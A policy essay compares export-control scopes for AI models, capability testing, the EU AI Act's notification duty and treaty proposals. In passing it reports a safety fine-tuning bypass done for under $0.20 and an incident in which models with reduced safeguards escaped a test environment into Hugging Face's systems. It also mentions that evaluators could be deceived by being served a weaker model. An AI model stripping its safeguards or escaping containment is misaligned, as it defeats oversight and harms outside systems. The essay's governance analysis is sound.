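The comparison with sequences fails for a model behind an API because the customer gets no copy and depends on the owner for every answer. A scientist who downloads a sequence has a complete copy and never needs the database again. A better biological comparison would be a laboratory that keeps a virus in a locked freezer and runs experiments on it for outside customers. The CBD's parties gave up on case-by-case consent largely because they could not follow millions of copies. API access creates no copies to follow, so a model's owner cannot use that reason to justify ignoring who uses the model.

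Screening DNA orders can still help when a hosted model's answer is itself a sequence. If the model designs a toxin gene, the customer must get the DNA made, and the company making it may catch what the model's owner missed. A working computer exploit gets no such second check, because the customer can run it at once.

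## Comparing possible scopes on the same cases

A law on the movement of AI models could cover the weights file alone, every model that people make from it, any model with a certain measured ability, or use of a model as well as its transfer. The differences between these four scopes are easier to see when each is applied to the same events.

### Four rules and seven cases

In this example, the United States has listed one American closed model because it can write complete exploits, which are programs that take over a computer through a flaw in its software. The weights rule requires a licence to send the model's weights file abroad, but not to send an altered copy. The descent rule also covers fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies. The capability rule requires a licence to send abroad any model, whatever its ancestry, that scores above a set level in a test of writing exploits. The access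 rule covers the same transfers as the descent rule, and also any use of the listed model or its descendants by someone abroad. None of the four rules exempts published weights.

| Case | Weights rule | Descent rule | Capability rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to its own servers in Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
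| A Brazilian firm with a lawful copy fine-tunes it to draft hospital letters and sends the result to Angola | No | Yes | If it still scores above the level | Yes |
| A Vietnamese laboratory trains a student on bought answers and sells it to Egypt | No | No | If it scores above the level | Not the student, but perhaps the original queries |
| An engineer in Toronto uses the model through an API | No | No | No | Yes |
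| The developer fine-tunes the model for a shipbuilder in Busan and hosts the result | No | No | No | Yes |
| A Boston firm sends only an adapter to a customer in São Paulo who already has the model | No | Depends on the wording | Only if officials test it with its base | Depends on the wording |

In the first two cases the developer needs a licence under every rule, and it knows what it is sending. In the second case, however, anyone who later emails a downloaded copy to a colleague abroad is also exporting the listed file, so huge numbers of ordinary users would need licences. A legislature would have to end the control on a file once it is public and focus entirely on the decision before release.

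The hospital-letter model needs no licence under the weights rule because it is a different file, although it can probably still write exploits. The descent and capability rules both cover it. If the firm had pruned the model until it could only sort letters by department, the model would still need a licence under the descent rule but not under the capability rule. Under either rule, the United States would have to claim authority over a shipment between two other countries, or Brazil would need its own rule.

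Only the capability rule covers the Vietnamese student model, and only if Vietnam adopts it, because the United States has little control over a model trained and sold elsewhere. The access rule would apply earlier, when foreign customers asked the questions whose answers the laboratory later bought. But a licensing officer would have had no reason to refuse those customers, because they and their questions were ordinary.

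The engineer in Toronto and the shipbuilder in Busan receive no file, so three of the four rules do not cover them. Leaving out the engineer may be acceptable because it keeps ordinary use unrestricted. Leaving out hosted fine-tuning is more serious. The researchers Gomes cites undid a closed model's safeguards through its owner's fine-tuning service, using only ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. A foreign customer could do the same to the listed model while its weights stayed in Virginia.

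The adapter is mostly a drafting problem. A descent rule would miss it if the rule covers "models" made from the listed one, but would include it if the rule covers "files trained to alter" the listed one. A simple capability test would not help, because the base model already scores above the threshold and would do so with any adapter, even one that only improves its Portuguese. Officials would have to compare the base model's scores with and without the adapter.

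### Licences and inspectors

Suppose that in one year the developer keeps 20 copies of the listed model abroad, other firms send 200 altered copies across borders, and 40 million people abroad use the service. The weights rule would require 20 licence decisions and the descent rule 220. The capability rule may require nearly as many as the descent rule, because a lightly altered copy usually keeps its parent's ability. It would also require one for each unrelated model above the capability level. The access rule would require more than 40 million, unless officials license whole organisations or kinds of use.

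The weights rule is therefore the easiest to administer. Most of the harmless activity it catches is the developer's own, such as keeping a backup in Ireland. An export agency can check compliance by reading the developer's transfer logs, visiting the foreign data centre and comparing the file's fingerprint with the listed one. But someone can avoid the rule with an hour of fine-tuning, and it does not cover students or any remote use.

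Under the descent rule, fine-tuning a model for an hour no longer exempts it, but the rule still doesn't cover student models or remote use of the original. It also covers descendants that have lost the dangerous ability. The agency has to rely on what firms declare about a model's parents, though ancestry tests can catch some false declarations.

The capability rule exempts the letter sorter but covers some well-meant work. A university's model for finding and repairing flaws in hospital software may exceed the level, since finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. The rule doesn't cover remote use or any danger that nobody has written a test for. Only an organisation with skilled evaluators can check compliance, and most countries don't have one.

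Almost all the use that the access rule covers is harmless, since most of the 40 million users want help with an essay or a spreadsheet. The rule misses student models and services that foreign developers run on their own models. Only the provider sees who is using the model, so the state has to trust the provider or inspect it. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. That finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have modest skills. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

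No single rule does well on all seven cases. A state that wants to deny an adversary an ability would probably do best to apply the capability rule to files, and a narrow access rule to hosted fine-tuning and to versions with fewer safeguards. It would use the descent rule to decide which files to test first. The engineer in Toronto would then need no licence.

All four rules also fail to cover incidents that involve no transfer and no customer. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss one from July 2026, when OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, reached Hugging Face's production systems. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how anyone runs it. Export law can't do much about such an incident, because the models stayed with their developer.

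### Measuring ability before and after a transfer

A capability trigger needs a test, a threshold and someone to run the test. For computer attacks, suitable tests exist, such as the exploit-writing tasks and the simulated company network that British and American evaluators used on Kimi K3. The tests for chemical and biological weapons are weaker because nobody can safely let a model guide someone through making such a weapon, so evaluators have to rely on written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and expert judgement.

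Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, which is too few to measure its success rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so an official with a trigger at 5 per cent could not tell whether the model was above or below it. More attempts would help a great deal. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of failing 59 independent attempts in a row (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), so 59 failures would be fairly good evidence that a model's true rate is below 5 per cent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt on a similar simulation at about £65, so all 59 would cost about £3,800. The larger expense is building realistic tests and keeping them secret so that developers cannot train models to fail them.

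The level is harder to choose than the number of attempts. The same British agency reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. At that speed, a fixed level would soon cover most new models, including free ones. The EU AI Act uses a moving level, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That suits a law about the largest developers, but under an export control it could allow a dangerous model to be exported freely once a better one appeared. A fixed level tied to a particular harm is better, with an exemption for models that add nothing to what people can already download.

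Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), safeguards are not a reason to take a model out of the highest risk class. An export agency should take the same view of weights, because the recipient can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. It should test a hosted service as foreign customers receive it, since the safeguards stay on the provider's servers.

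Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, but they benefit from a low score, so a public body should repeat the most important tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a training-compute threshold as a first filter, followed by evaluations at AI safety institutes or other public bodies. The threshold keeps the number of tests manageable, but it will miss small biological models and fine-tunes that use little compute.

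International bodies could help states that have no evaluators. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could help develop common benchmarks and pool experts from its members. The organisation has already hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety. A ministry in Luanda could then use a result from London or The Hague without repeating the test, provided it trusted the tester.

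Testing becomes much harder once a model has been exported. A foreign holder can refuse to hand over the weights. If it offers only an API, it can connect evaluators to a weaker model than the one its customers use. Ansari lists this kind of deception among the threats that any check on providers must address. The holder may also have fine-tuned the model since the last test, connected it to hacking tools or given it more time to reason. Even an accurate result may come too late, because the original exporter can't recall the weights.

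States should therefore require the test before the first transfer and make the licence conditional on the recipient testing any altered copy before sending it on. The Brazilian hospital-letter firm would have to pay to test its altered copy. If it altered the model only slightly, it could instead skip the test and accept that the copy has the same status as the original.

### The European two-week notice

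The EU AI Act already requires notification for models with systemic risk, in practice those trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. The Act's purpose is to regulate the European market, but this duty shows how a rule can cover access without counting users.

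The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start running before training begins. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. A company that expects to use 3 × 10^25 operations should send the notice within two weeks of making that estimate, probably months before anyone in Europe can use the model. If a company first plans for 9 × 10^24 operations and later decides to add 2 × 10^24 in training, the two weeks run from the later decision.

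The notice can be short. It should give the estimated operations to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated them. The provider may add arguments that the model doesn't belong in the class, supported by actual or forecast test results, but it must meet the duties for such models while the Commission considers those arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify again. Article 52 does not require a provider to wait for a reply before releasing the model. If a provider sends no notice, the Commission can put the model in the class itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

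A provider based outside the EU has these duties if it places a model on the European market. According to the Commission, it can do so through an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app or a copy on a customer's own machines. If an American company opens an API to 100 million people in Europe, it has to send one notice for the model, even if all the weights stay in Virginia, and its users don't have to prove their nationality. The Commission also treats some models that no one outside the company uses as placed on the market, if the company relies on them for processes that are essential to its products or that affect people's rights.

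A developer that publishes weights must notify too. The Act counts free supply if it is part of a commercial activity, and the European Commission says the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. The European duty may still not cover a case that the American control on weights covered. If a company keeps a copy in Frankfurt only to serve customers in Asia, it is not obviously supplying the model to the European market, even though the weights are in Germany.

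The Commission also addresses models that arrive through a third country. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Spain. The Commission treats the developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly excluded the European market, in which case the Singaporean firm is the provider. For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission says that control of the weights may help to decide who has modified the model, which suggests it is the company running the service.

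The notice gives little warning of danger, since an operation count does not show whether a model can write exploits. According to the law firm BCLP, developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. An early notice with one number, followed by a fuller report shortly before release, would also suit an agreement between states.

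### Proposals for agreements between states

Published AI treaty proposals mostly cover developing models rather than exporting them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a worldwide moratorium on training above a compute threshold, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would prevent anyone from creating or deploying superintelligence and depends on states being able to verify each other's compliance. If either treaty worked, there would be fewer dangerous models to export, but states would still need a rule for exporting the models that remained lawful.

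The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closer to a notification duty. It proposes cross-border reporting on high-risk frontier models and cites the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That convention, which governments agreed in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to warn others when radiation from an accident may reach them. It is therefore a better precedent for reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face, when the victim is in another country, than for reporting planned transfers.

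*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to a leading model as part of a bargain, and cites the Cartagena and Nagoya Protocols as earlier deals between richer and poorer countries. It compares two ways for an American-led partnership to share the model. People in participating states could use its API directly, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed company in each state, which would run it and sell access locally. Inspectors would monitor that company to stop it from copying the weights or fine-tuning the model in ways that add dangerous capabilities. Transferring the model would better protect a partner against a sudden shutdown, because the machines would be on its own territory, but it would create another copy for thieves to target.

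Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, complain that most proposals for AI institutions skip the details of treaty design. They favour a framework convention, a broad treaty to which states add detailed protocols later, but would include specific duties from the start where states already agree. A duty to notify could plausibly be one of these, since it burdens a state much less than a ban.

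No one appears to have published a draft procedure for notifying another state of a model's transfer or seeking its consent. The design below is therefore inferred from the treaties on chemicals, waste and modified organisms, and from the European duty.

### What a notice would contain

States would first have to decide what one notice covers. If each version needed a separate notice for each country, a developer that updates its model every month and offers it in 100 countries would send 1,200 notices a year. The European Commission avoids this by treating everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. This is sensible, but it would hide differences that importing states care about. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and a government might welcome the first but want to know who had access to the second.

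A notice should therefore name the family of models from one training run and list the forms in which people abroad can access it. These might include downloadable weights, a closed copy in a foreign data centre, a service with full safeguards, a service with fewer, and fine-tuning on the provider's servers. The developer would enter this information once, in a register open to every participating state. The register could also hold each state's decisions. The Rotterdam Convention already circulates national decisions on chemicals among its members, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental treaties.

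The duty would apply the first time a model family becomes available in a country in a particular form. A second data centre in Brazil would need no new notice, but a change from API access to downloadable weights would, because the provider can no longer withdraw access once the weights are downloaded. Anyone who sends an altered copy to a third country would file a short entry giving the original model's registration number and describing the change. If the Brazilian firm failed to do this for its hospital-letter model, officials in Angola could still look up the original model once they knew its name.

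Most updates should need no new notice. A developer should file one if a test shows that a dangerous ability has reached a higher level, or if the developer weakens the safeguards that foreign customers rely on. Repairs to safeguards should go ahead at once, since a waiting period would leave everyone exposed to a known jailbreak.

The deadlines should depend on whether anyone can undo the transfer. Published weights should require thirty days' notice. Two weeks would be enough for a hosted service, and a provider could notify on the day of launch if it agreed to suspend the service when a serious problem emerged. The European practice of notifying before training begins would not work between rivals because it would reveal each laboratory's plans, so that early notice should go only to the developer's own government.

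Under a simple notification duty, the transfer goes ahead when the notice period ends, even if the receiving state has not replied. If some states insist on consent, the effect of silence should again depend on how the model is supplied. For a hosted service, silence could count as permission, because a state that objects a month later can still order the provider to stop serving its residents. A closed copy on a state's territory is harder to take back, so the developer should wait for an answer. Waiting protects a country whose small ministry misses the deadline, but it could also leave that country without a model it wants. Each state should therefore be able to declare in advance that its silence counts as consent, as the Cartagena Protocol allows. Consent cannot work for a public release, which reaches every state at once.

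Notices about AI models need to protect secrets more carefully than notices in the chemicals trade. An attacker might learn from a detailed notice which kinds of software the model is good at breaking into, or a competitor might learn how its developer trained it. The public entry should give the developer's name, the model family, the forms of access, the file's fingerprint if anyone outside the company will hold a copy, and which test levels the model has passed. The operation count and full test results could go to the developer's government and to other governments that agree to protect them. European law makes a similar division. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while respecting trade secrets, and it receives providers' documents through a confidential platform called EU SEND.

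A developer should not be able to mark everything as secret. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter cannot claim confidentiality for its name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment or emergency plans. The equivalent list for a model would include a contact who can be reached at any hour, because a government that discovers an attack would need to reach the developer quickly.

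### Who would accept it

Supplier states would find notification easier to accept than consent, because notification gives no foreign government a veto over their companies. They would still have reasons to resist. The United States would have to notify China as well as Canada. It also may not want to bind itself to a fixed procedure for using the power the access rule gives it, which it has already used once, in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

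China's position is probably mixed. The report of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls. It says these controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. For the second claim it cites an article about the American AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, so that claim can only be a prediction. Contributors to the report included staff of Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, whose business abroad depends on being able to offer their models. A duty to give notice is compatible with the report's position, but a thirty-day wait before publishing weights would delay Chinese laboratories more than American ones, because the Chinese laboratories publish more of the leading open models.

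States that depend on foreign AI models care at least as much about losing a model as about receiving one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind leading AI systems. They recommend guarantees of access and a reserve of open-weight models, and they advise other states to run models on their own hardware and pool resources with their neighbours. A register would help these states if providers and governments also had to announce withdrawals in it. For example, thirty days' warning of a withdrawal might help a hospital network in Portugal more than any description of the model when it arrived.

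Developers benefit from rules they can apply before they spend money. That favours a compute threshold over a capability level, and a single register over separate forms for each country. Large companies could easily do the testing and reporting, and might not mind if the work discouraged smaller rivals. Governments should therefore pay for testing at universities and small firms whose models might exceed the capability level.

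Open-source advocates object most to the descent rule, under which a person who adapts a public model for a local clinic might need a foreign government's permission. They would object less to a notice that expires after thirty days and leaves everyone free to use, alter and share the model. Gomes goes further and argues that regulators are controlling the wrong thing. He would let the weights circulate and put verifiable safeguards into the chips that run models, overseen by an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such chips could in principle check a student or a fine-tune without knowing where it came from. But Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the safeguards are a problem, and people already run compressed models on ordinary home computers.
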